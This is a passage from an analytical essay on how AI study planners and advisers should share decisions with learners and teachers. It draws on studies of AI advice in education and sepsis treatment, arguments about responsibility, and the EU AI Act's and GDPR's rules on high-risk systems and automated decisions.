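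The students then designed improvements, and ten of their 17 storyboards moved the advice to before students sent the prompt. One group proposed a small card that students could dismiss or open for step-by-step help, and another put the comments in a separate area beside the chat. A third wanted suggestions that students could add to a prompt before sending it. The other two groups proposed a saved history of advice with a setting for experience, and a small indicator that expanded on request.

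These proposals deal well with bad timing and clutter, and some would let students correct ChatWise's assumptions about them. But they answer only part of the objection, because in most of them the system still judges which prompts need work. Making advice easy to dismiss gives control back to students, but a student who accepts proposals without reading them will probably dismiss advice the same way. There is a hint of this in the chat logs, where students tended to bypass ChatWise when they wanted complete code or a full draft, which is when they were handing over the most work. Nobody has built or tested the proposals, and the students who made them already knew a lot about AI and learning.

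In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI that gave full answers on request. Between exercises, some saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Their odds of requesting a full answer fell by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47), and their odds of success on an unaided test rose by about half (1.51). If 60% would have answered a test question correctly without the messages, about 69% would with them. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect.

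The messages left every option open, so reducing over-reliance doesn't always require taking control away. They still pushed people towards one view of good learning, but that matters less when everyone is there to practise fractions than when a student is choosing between algebra and essays. A system without such messages also influences the student, for example through a large "accept" button. It is probably fairest to let students choose the friction in advance, while they are rested and have no proposal in front of them. That doesn't help a student who declines all of it, but when two hours of algebra a week are at stake, the planner should allow that choice.

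### One question before accepting

For the planner, asking about assumptions is enough, so I would not add other remedies. When the student taps "accept" on the two-hour switch, the screen could show: "This assumes that Tuesday's test shows what you can do, and that you can spare two hours a week from your essays. Is either assumption wrong?" The student can answer "The test was misleading", "I need the essay practice" or "Both seem right". The first answer leads to a short unaided retest, the second to a smaller change, and the third to the new timetable.

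The planner would explain the question during setup and let the student turn it off at any time. It should skip the question for trivial changes, such as moving a session from Tuesday to Wednesday, and when the student has already edited the proposal. If the student picks "Both seem right" within a second or two on two proposals in a row, they are using the question as a second "accept" button, and the planner should drop it. The planner should stop asking from the third week regardless, because the student then starts drafting the timetable and has to make those assumptions themselves. With one proposal a week, the student would see the question only two or three times.

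## Adapting the design when a wrong decision is costly

One question before the student accepts a proposal is enough when the decision concerns two hours a week that they can take back. It would be a weak safeguard for choosing a degree and an even weaker one for treating a patient. Those decisions are high-stakes for different reasons. A mistake can be expensive, hard to undo, or harmful to someone other than the person deciding, and each problem calls for a different design change.

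### Three kinds of stakes

When a mistake would be serious, it is worth having a second person review the decision. Suppose three in ten proposals are bad and a student accepts three in ten of the bad ones. That makes nine bad changes per hundred proposals. A teacher who reviews each case independently, and misses problems as often as the student does, would let through about three of the nine. A teacher who first sees that the planner recommended the change and the student agreed might let through seven. The reviewer should therefore form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Review still takes time and will block some good changes, so it makes sense for choosing a degree but not for planning an hour of algebra.

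Mistakes that are hard to undo call for staged commitment, which means taking a decision in steps and checking the results before each new step. A student who is unsure about physics can take one physics course before choosing it as a degree. An irreversible mistake can seem minor at the time, such as missing an exam entry deadline through a moment's inattention. A useless private tutor may be expensive, but the student can stop after any lesson.

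When a wrong decision would harm someone else, the learner's authority needs limits. A student may reasonably risk their own essay marks, but a trainee doctor can't consent to a risk on the patient's behalf. The limits can apply only to riskier actions, so a trainee might need approval to start a drug but not to call for help.

| Decision | How large is the loss? | Can the learner undo it? | Who bears it? |
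|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two study hours | Small | Yes, until the last weeks | The student |
| Choosing a degree | Large | Partly, often at the price of a year | Mostly the student |
| Treating a patient | Possibly fatal | Often not | The patient |

### Exam preparation: review while there is time

In exam preparation, the student bears the loss and the main difficulty is lack of time. Suppose moving two hours a week to algebra has a 60% chance of helping. For simplicity, each hour moved is worth +1 if the move helps and −1 if it doesn't, and a test after two weeks shows which.

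| Plan for the six weeks | If the switch is right | If it is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move two hours a week and never review | +12 | −12 | 2.4 |
| Move one hour, review after two weeks, then move two or none | +10 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Move two hours, review after two weeks, then continue or go back | +12 | −4 | 5.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from the review, not from starting small. Moving one hour first would be better only if the switch were more likely to be wrong than right, or if losing an hour of essays did at least one and a half times as much harm as an hour of algebra did good.

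A review date also lets the student experiment. With six weeks left, the third plan is worth trying if the chance that the switch is right exceeds 25%. That threshold rises to 40% with three weeks left and 50% with two, when the review would fall on the test date, too late to change anything. These figures overstate the value of the review, since two weeks may produce dozens of algebra answers but only one essay mark. Still, the planner should propose experiments early and very few changes in the last two weeks. If it finds a strong reason for a late change, a short conversation with a teacher can partly replace the review that the student no longer has time for.

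### Planning a day on Mars

NASA faced a similar problem, with less room for error, in planning the activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. From 2004, its staff did this with MAPGEN, a mixed-initiative planning program. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make in a day. Each rover had limited power, time and data storage, and safety rules prohibited some activities from running at the same time.

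Staff could have MAPGEN plan everything, have it fit in a few chosen activities, or place activities by hand. If someone dragged an activity to a new time, the program moved others to keep the plan within its timing rules. Staff tended to build plans a few activities at a time, partly because a complete machine-made plan was hard to understand and check. Other team members reviewed the plan before anyone sent it, because a rover would act on it long before anyone could correct it.

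MAPGEN kept track of what was possible, while people decided which observations were worth making. A study planner can divide the work the same way by blocking sessions that overlap with an exam but letting the student decide how to balance algebra and essays. The comparison is limited because the rover staff were trained professionals, and MAPGEN wasn't being used to teach them how to plan.

### Courses and degrees: the pull of the safer path

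Some course-advising systems, such as the one in *A Hybrid AI Framework for Academic Advising* (2026), start from predicted grades. Such a system can predict accurately and still give bad advice. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of completing a business degree and a 70% chance of completing a physics degree, but would value the physics degree twice as much. If the business degree is worth 1, physics has the higher expected value (1.4 compared with 0.9). A system can't make this comparison without input from the student about what they value. Borchers and colleagues warn that designers often build in assumptions about what learners should value, such as speed or completion, without stating them.

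Prejudice can make the problem worse. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports experts' fears that software could steer students towards a "less risky" field. Because the risk scores differed by race, they expected it to push Black students in particular out of science and engineering. One expert doubted that removing race would help, since algorithms can infer it from other data. Adding a human adviser may not help either, because advisers may be less likely to recommend a demanding course to a student predicted to fail, as Inside Higher Ed has reported. Predictions can also influence students directly. *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (2021) found signs that students who saw predicted grades concentrated on maximising them and neglected their workload.

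Language models make assumptions when they know little about a student. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and answer questions about 900 short descriptions of students, changing only a label such as "low-income" or "affluent". When a description contained only the label, the models rated low-income students' future paths 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than an unlabelled student's, and affluent students' paths 0.39 points higher. When the descriptions included average grades and attendance figures, the typical effect of such labels fell from 0.31 to 0.08.

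The models gave African American girls more ambitious college recommendations than unlabelled students, so not every bias followed human prejudice. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested three smaller open models in *Where Should I Study?* and found that their suggestions of universities and programmes often reinforced gender stereotypes.

Adamczyk and colleagues made each model pick one of four answers, even when the only information they gave it about a student was that the student was poor. A good counsellor would have asked for more information, and an advising system should do the same.

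### When predictions widen the choice

Predictions can also make pupils more ambitious. In New York City, pupils rank high school programmes from a choice of more than 900, and a central algorithm assigns the places. For *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with the city's schools to send some pupils a personal list of nearby, high-performing programmes where that pupil's predicted chance of admission was at least 99%.

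Of the 444 applicants in the group that received lists, 16.4% applied to a listed programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a programme that would have been on their list. In the group that received lists, 5.6% got a place at one of these programmes, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The system filtered programmes strictly by predicted success, removing even programmes that would probably have accepted the pupil, and then selected from the rest by quality. A degree adviser could use a looser filter and then select by the student's own goals.

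This advice can also hurt other people. In Chiang and colleagues' simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every eligible pupil filled some programmes so quickly that they turned away pupils with supposedly near-certain places. Pupils with few good schools nearby fared worst. Chiang and colleagues therefore capped how many pupils the system could send towards each programme, aiming to keep acceptance rates at 80% or more, a minimum well below the 99% promised in the city's guidance. No recommended programme rejected a pupil in the trial, but this was a weak test of the cap because 444 pupils are probably too few to crowd a city's schools.

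### Freedom to refuse, and someone to talk to

*How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (Godfrey, 2025) examined the records of about 21,700 students at an American university. A questionnaire, not an AI, determined whether the university recommended the standard writing course or a remedial one first, and students could enrol in either. Students just below the cut-off, who got the more cautious remedial recommendation, did about as well in the standard course as students just above it.

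Earlier research found that compulsory remedial placement did substantial harm, so letting students refuse it may protect those whose test scores understate their ability. But Godfrey did not compare the voluntary system with a compulsory one, and nearly 99% of students passed the standard course, which left little room for pass rates to differ. The number of students who refused is also unclear. In the paper's text, 2,234 students went against the remedial recommendation and 1,377 followed it, but a table implies that only about 30% refused.

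*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), a vision for AI advising, calls for AI agents to pass consequential decisions to a human adviser. This is useful only if the adviser knows something the system doesn't. A trial at Georgia State University, in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to suggest, provides some evidence that advisers do. *Discretion in the Loop* estimates that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information unavailable to the algorithm. The university also restricts how it uses its scores. According to The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*, the scores draw on academic and financial-aid records but not on race, postcode or mental health.

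Human advisers can often disagree with an AI about which subject a student should study. In *AI-Augmented Advising*, Lekan and Pardos (2025) gave the interests and goals of 33 undecided students to GPT-4 and to 25 university advisers. The advisers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness but agreed with its choice of degree subject only 33% of the time. Advisers who saw its recommendation before making their own agreed more often. The difference was not significant, but it is another reason to ask reviewers for their opinion before showing them the AI's.

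None of this shows that AI advice helps students choose degrees that suit them better. *SmartCourse* (2025) evaluates an AI course adviser on 25 test questions rather than on students' decisions. Two trials registered in 2026 should provide better evidence. *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* compares a chatbot with an existing guidance website, and *AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck, 2026) tests chatbot guidance on students across Germany.

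Until then, an AI adviser for degree choices should ask students what they want before showing a prediction, and it should keep their preferred subject on the list even when the odds are poor. It can also point out choices that keep both options open, such as a first year that counts towards either degree.

### Clinical training: the learner proposes

In hospitals, trainees often make the proposal. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed the morning rounds of six intensive care teams. Trainees and nurses reported on each patient and recommended what to do, the team discussed it, and a senior clinician approved the plan.

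When an AI is added, it makes a suggestion to the trainee, who then makes one to the supervisor. The supervisor may not be able to tell whether the trainee worked out the plan or copied it. To address this, the trainee could write down a plan before seeing the AI's, then present both and explain any change. Gajos and Mamykina found that choosing first did not by itself help people learn, so the teaching would have to come from the discussion with the supervisor. The supervisor could also extend the trainee's authority one decision at a time, for example by letting them adjust fluids within a set range but not add a second drug.

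The same paper shows how easily an AI can influence someone at this stage. Its second study involved 25 fellows, doctors who have finished their general training and are just beginning to make patient care decisions on their own. They talked through four complex cases of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In three of the cases, they saw information from an AI, such as a risk estimate, an unusual feature of the patient, a summary of what other doctors had done, or a recommended treatment.

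For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine started them. Only one of the six fellows without the AI considered it. The displays gave different information about diuretics beyond mentioning them, so a mention alone seems to have been enough to make some fellows consider them.

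Information about the patient had a different effect. When the AI flagged another patient's history of heart valve disease, four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for more evidence about the heart before deciding on fluids. This kind of help seems better for a trainee because it points out a problem without supplying the plan. But Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were good.

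### The sepsis experiment

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) did measure this, with more experienced doctors, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In their experiment, 228 critical-care physicians in the United States decided how to manage patients' fluids and blood-pressure drugs over the next four hours.

The AI compared each patient with the 100 most similar past patients and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, following its advice was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems. The experiment used six complex cases because doctors most want help with such cases.

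Each physician treated between four and six of the cases on paper, choosing among 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without the AI. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's output, rated every possible treatment from 1 to 7. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that case.

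| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a recommended treatment did significantly better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). The originally planned analysis, which used the full range of ratings, supports the same conclusion much less strongly (p = 0.049). No form of advice differed significantly from having no AI, although the recommended treatment came close (p = 0.077).

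Most of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% reflects what physicians could already do, rather than an ability to turn bad advice into good decisions, since they made optimal decisions 47.1% of the time without the AI. The recommendation added at most about nine percentage points, and that could be chance. Surprisingly, such poor advice did not make their decisions worse.

This is likely because physicians adapted the advice. Those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without the AI, and they were no more likely to do so when the recommendation was good. But when it was poor, they seemed to choose a neighbouring treatment more often, such as the recommended fluids with a different drug plan (38.8%, up from 25.5%). These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis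 after collecting the data, so the finding needs a new test.

The physicians' comments fit this explanation. One wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Several who saw options to consider complained that the options conflicted, and 23 people wanted to be told what to do rather than what to avoid.

People adapt advice outside medicine too. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 products and could revise the split after seeing an AI's recommendation. Of those who revised it, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. A screen with only "accept" and "refuse" buttons would prevent partial changes like these, which is a good reason to let the student move one hour instead of two.

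The result suggests that a less prescriptive format doesn't always protect people from bad advice. It is less relevant to Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of only listing them.

### Seeing the AI's answer last

Another way to protect patients is to withhold the AI's output until clinicians have decided. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes 18 months of work at a Norwegian hospital on an AI that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of an infant. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants. The hospital let the developers show each estimate only after the clinicians had chosen the next step in the child's care.

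At first the clinicians saw only a percentage. One of them, slightly worried about an infant the AI had given a 1% risk, asked what in the video had led to that score. The developers then added a graph of the risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the stretches the AI rated as higher risk and judge the infant's movements themselves.

The most serious disagreement was over the eighth infant, whom the clinicians considered low-risk and the AI put at 76%. One clinician first thought, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which went poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. The AI acted as a second reader, and the disagreement led to an inexpensive extra check instead of a new diagnosis. There were only nine infants and no follow-up results,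 so it is unclear whether the clinicians or the AI was right.

### What qualified doctors can't tell us about learners

In the sepsis experiment, 78% of the physicians called themselves experts in treating sepsis, and 92% had at least five years of intensive care experience. To adapt a recommendation, they had to recognise which part of it was wrong. A beginner may have no plan to compare it with, and might accept the whole recommendation or change the part that was right. The experiment also measured decisions, not learning, so it doesn't rule out that a trainee could make good decisions with the recommendations and be no better prepared to work without them.

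The fellows are closer to learners, but they were already doctors and nobody tested their decisions. The medical trainees in He and colleagues' lung-scan experiments learned from AI help, but they were reading practice cases, with no patient waiting for treatment and no supervisor to persuade. The experiments therefore can't show how much authority a trainee should have on a ward.

Some lessons probably carry over. An AI that is accurate on average may be weakest in the unusual cases where people most want help, and testing its advice alone won't show how people will use it. A student planner should therefore be tested with students in unusual circumstances, such as someone returning to study after an illness. But showing a single recommendation won't necessarily work for beginners just because it worked for experienced doctors.

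### More authority or less?

The strongest argument for giving learners more authority as the stakes rise is that large decisions depend most on what a person values. A system can estimate whether a student will pass physics, but whether the course is worth the risk depends on what the student cares about. The system's mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same groups, and the right to refuse its proposals protects students who differ from the averages it relies on. Finally, learners will have to make serious decisions without supervision, and a trainee who has only watched a senior doctor decide will make their first one when nobody is there to correct it.

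The best argument for giving learners less authority is that people learn from mistakes only if they survive them with other options left. A student who drops mathematics at 16 may discover two years later that it is too late to apply for engineering. Restricting that one choice could leave the student with more freedom later. Beginners also have trouble judging how much they don't know, and even experienced physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time without help. And patients are entitled to competent treatment, regardless of what a trainee would learn from a mistake.

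The argument for giving learners less authority is strongest when someone else bears the loss. A supervisor should then have the final say, while the trainee still commits to a plan and defends it. When the loss is mainly the learner's own, it is better to slow the decision down than to take it away. A university could require a student to talk to an adviser and wait a week before changing degree, then accept the student's decision. A school may need to go further with a 16-year-old about to close off a whole field, but it should have to show that the choice would be hard to reverse, not just that the student's predicted grade is low.

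## Who answers for the outcome, and what the law requires

Suppose the student accepts the planner's proposal in the first week and gives up both essay sessions for algebra. The student hardly writes another essay before the exam, passes mathematics and fails the essay paper. The student had the final say, and the planner's history shows a tap on "accept", but that doesn't settle who is responsible, because other people shaped the choice before the student saw it.

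People usually answer for an outcome to the extent that they could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Here, no one person had all of the control or all of the knowledge:

| | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Whether to accept, and whether to write essays outside the plan | That they had stopped writing essays |
| Teacher | Essay homework and feedback | The latest essay marks, but perhaps not the new timetable |
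| School | Whether to recommend the planner, and how much time staff had to check it | Whatever it had asked the developer before adopting it |
| Developer | Which results counted, which options appeared, and whether the proposal came with a review date | How often students accept, and how often the planner has no essay marks |

If the screen showed falling essay marks and the student dismissed two reviews, most of the responsibility is the student's. If the planner had those marks and left them out, the developer bears more of the responsibility. If the student had chosen not to share them, the planner could not have warned about them, but it should have shown that they were missing.

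The developer can also see a pattern that no single student can. Suppose 10,000 students receive a similar proposal, it is wrong for 2,000 of them, and four in five of those students accept it. The developer can predict about 1,600 bad changes, though nobody can predict which students will make them. It seems fair to hold each student responsible for their own choice and the developer for the total number of bad changes.

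### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control over it. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

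One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on this effect of automation.

The student had weeks to reconsider rather than the minutes the pilots had, but much less training. A planner that drafts every timetable may also leave the student with little practice in judging one.

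In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm. Saying that "the student always decides" could similarly end a school's discussion about whether the planner's proposals are any good.

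A defender of learner authority can reply that it is fair to hold students responsible for a choice if they knew they could refuse, had a workable alternative on the same screen, and can later show what information the planner gave them. Holding them responsible under those conditions treats them as people whose decisions count. If students never answer for their decisions, someone else will eventually want to make those decisions for them.

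This is a good reply to Elish, but it only partly answers Green. A student with clear authority, real alternatives and a complete record can still fail to spot a bad proposal. A school that relies on students to catch the planner's mistakes therefore needs evidence that they do.

### What the record needs to hold

The planner's history helps the student undo a change. A record that can settle a dispute has to contain more, because an outsider must be able to work out what was on the screen and what was missing from it. For the failed essay paper, it might look like this:

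| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence shown | Tuesday's algebra test and one homework problem |
| Evidence held back | Two essay marks, available only through a link |
| Options shown | Timetables that move no hours, one hour or two hours to algebra |
| Options omitted, with the reason | "More essay practice", which the planner ranked lowest |
| Answer | Accepted without edits; said both assumptions seemed right |
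| Time taken | Four seconds; link not opened |
| Version | The planner's software and its threshold for making a proposal that day |

The fourth row would show that the planner had wrongly hidden an option. But the planner can only log options it considered and dropped. If it never considered full timed practice papers, they won't appear in the log. The developer should therefore also publish a list of the kinds of change the planner can propose.

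The time taken is the easiest entry to misread. A student who answers in four seconds may have read nothing, or may have already talked the change over with a teacher. One who takes ten minutes may have left the phone on a desk. Answer times across thousands of students can show the developer that hardly anyone reads a screen, but they prove little about any one student.

Detailed timings could also help the developer shift the blame to the student, since "you took four seconds" sounds like a strong defence. So the student should have a copy of the same record and be able to add comments to it. The developer should delete the detailed timings once the exam results are out and the appeal period has ended.

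### What teachers should review, and when they should overrule

A teacher with 30 students would have 30 proposals to review each week. At three minutes each, that would take an hour and a half, and most teachers would soon start approving them in bulk, signing students' plans without really checking them.

It would be better for the planner to flag a few kinds of proposal for the teacher, with the student's knowledge. These could include changes that clash with coursework, proposals that rest on only two or three unaided results, and any plan that removes the last regular practice for an exam paper. Under the last rule, the planner would have flagged the timetable in this case.

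The teacher should overrule the student only when coursework needs the time, or when a mistake would be very hard to reverse or would harm someone else. The record should then include the teacher's reason, and the student should be able to ask someone else to review the decision.

Students don't necessarily want to decide everything themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, studied a classroom tool that helps teachers switch students between solving algebra problems alone and tutoring each other. They asked 15 teachers and 10 students to rank storyboards showing different ways to share the decisions. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is the most preferred:

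| Decision | Students' favourite | Teachers' favourite | Students decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start working together | Students signal that they are ready and the teacher starts (1.2) | The same (1.7) | Students 4.4, teachers 3.6, out of 5 |
| Who works with whom | The teacher decides (1.9) | The teacher picks partners and students pick roles (2.2) | Students 5.4, teachers 4.1, out of 7 |
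| What to work on | Students propose three tasks and the teacher picks (1.8) | The teacher proposes three tasks and students pick (1.6) | Students 3.5, teachers 3.7, out of 5 |

Students ranked deciding alone last every time. They worried, for example, that people would choose their friends and get nothing done. Yang and colleagues recommend letting students make proposals within limits the teacher sets, with the teacher still able to overrule them. They also suggest giving students more say as an activity goes on, because by then their views come from experience.

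Storyboard rankings from ten students are weak evidence, and the students disagreed widely about how to choose partners. These decisions also differ from planning revision, because choosing a partner affects another student and a class needs some common schedule, while moving an hour of revision at home affects only the person doing it. The study supports teacher control over group work and coursework better than it supports a general veto over a student's timetable.

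Oversight also conflicts with privacy. The teachers' favourite idea for keeping groups productive was software that alerts them when students type off-task words such as "video game". Students preferred to ask an automated helper, though they agreed very little on how to rank the ideas. The pupils interviewed in Germany expected constant monitoring to make them anxious.

Teachers can catch fewer of the planner's mistakes when they see less of what it does. A reasonable compromise is to show the teacher each flagged proposal and the reason for the flag, but not the full log or the answer times. If a student uses the planner privately and shares nothing, the teacher shouldn't have to take the blame for proposals they had no chance to check.

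### Which educational uses count as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, apart from the uses it bans outright. Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
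- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A planner that uses test results to decide what to propose seems to fit the second item. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, read it more narrowly. They separate summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve during a course. Under the draft, only systems that contribute to summative assessment fall under this item. The same planner could therefore be high-risk in one school and not in another:

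| How people use the planner | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| A student chooses it for their own revision | Not high-risk, unless it leads to a recognised credential |
| A school uses it to adapt practice and give feedback | Not high-risk |
| A teacher uses its reports to help decide end-of-year grades | High-risk |
| It suggests degree programmes that match a student's stated interests | Not high-risk |
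| A college uses it to assign students to courses | High-risk |

The second row is open to challenge, because Annex III expressly mentions outcomes that steer learning. The draft includes recommending remedial lessons among the purposes of evaluation, but then limits the category to summative assessment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that relies on the second row is therefore taking some legal risk.

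The fourth row may not cover every degree adviser either. The European Commission's example uses a student's preferences and chosen topics, while many real systems start from predicted grades.

A developer can't avoid the high-risk category by adding an "accept" button because, according to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose appears in Annex III. This addresses part of Green's worry, since a school can't argue that a grading system is low-risk on the grounds that the student has the final say. Borchers and colleagues similarly treat a "human in the loop" as a design feature that doesn't show who has authority. A degree-matching tool falls outside the category because of its purpose, which is to inform applicants rather than decide whether the university admits them.

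A planner can also become high-risk after a school adopts it. Suppose the developer intended the planner's reports only as feedback, but teachers start using them to set final grades. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. The school could therefore take on those duties even if nobody formally approved the new use.

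### Exemptions that rarely fit a learner model

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A system qualifies if its task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by year group
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as checking an exam for ambiguous wording
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the original judgement or influencing it without proper human review
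- preparing for an assessment, such as indexing or translating application documents

The draft interprets these exemptions strictly. A system that gives general information may be doing preparatory work, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates a particular case is not. A system that presented evidence instead of a recommendation would therefore still not qualify if the evidence included its assessment of the student.

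A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, interests or likely behaviour. A mastery estimate is profiling almost by definition, so a planner used for final grades could hardly qualify for an exemption. However, profiling doesn't make a private revision tool high-risk if the tool's purpose isn't listed in Annex III.

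A developer that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Amendments in 2026 shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### Oversight, explanations and the new dates

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. In practice the overseer would usually be a teacher, since a student is a poor choice to supervise the system that grades them.

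Article 14 requires that people have the means to oversee a system, but it doesn't itself require evidence that they catch mistakes, which Green wants. The Act's rules on logs also don't clearly require a planner to record the options it left out.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A student could use this right to question a grade. It would not help the student in the opening case, because the school made no decision about the two hours. The law therefore protects a student less when the student decides than when the school does, even if both rely on the same faulty estimate.

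The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other rules, apparently including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
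| Classification, oversight, logging and school duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a student could rely on Article 86 before then.

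A high-risk system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to state schools, developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Some developers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

### When a score is already the decision

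Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The AI Act doesn't replace these rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package, so developers should check the current text.

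The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The case (C-634/21) concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

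The closest parallel in education is a school that places students in advanced or basic classes using a planner's mastery estimate. If teachers follow the estimate almost every time, it may count as the decision, even though a teacher signs each placement. The school and the developer would then have to meet Article 22's conditions.

It is an open legal question, with arguments on each side, whether the same reasoning covers a learner who nearly always accepts proposals about their own plan. The argument for covering it is that the Court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not at who formally decided. A student who accepts 19 proposals out of 20 may be relying on the planner as heavily as the lender relied on SCHUFA. As with SCHUFA, only the developer can explain the estimate.

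Article 22 of the GDPR protects people who are *subject to* a decision. A loan applicant has no say in the lender's choice, while a student using a study planner both makes the decision and is affected by it. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that students depend on the planner, because its proposals may simply be good. Moving two study hours probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22. A court would have more reason to consider Article 22 if a student followed the planner's advice to drop a subject they needed for university, particularly if the school treated the planner's proposal as the default.

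The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle whether a student's tap on "accept" keeps a planner outside Article 22, and a developer would be unwise to assume that it always does. For serious proposals, the developer can provide a person who can review the proposal, listen to the student and change the result, as Article 22 would require if it applied.

### Guidance in Britain and the United States

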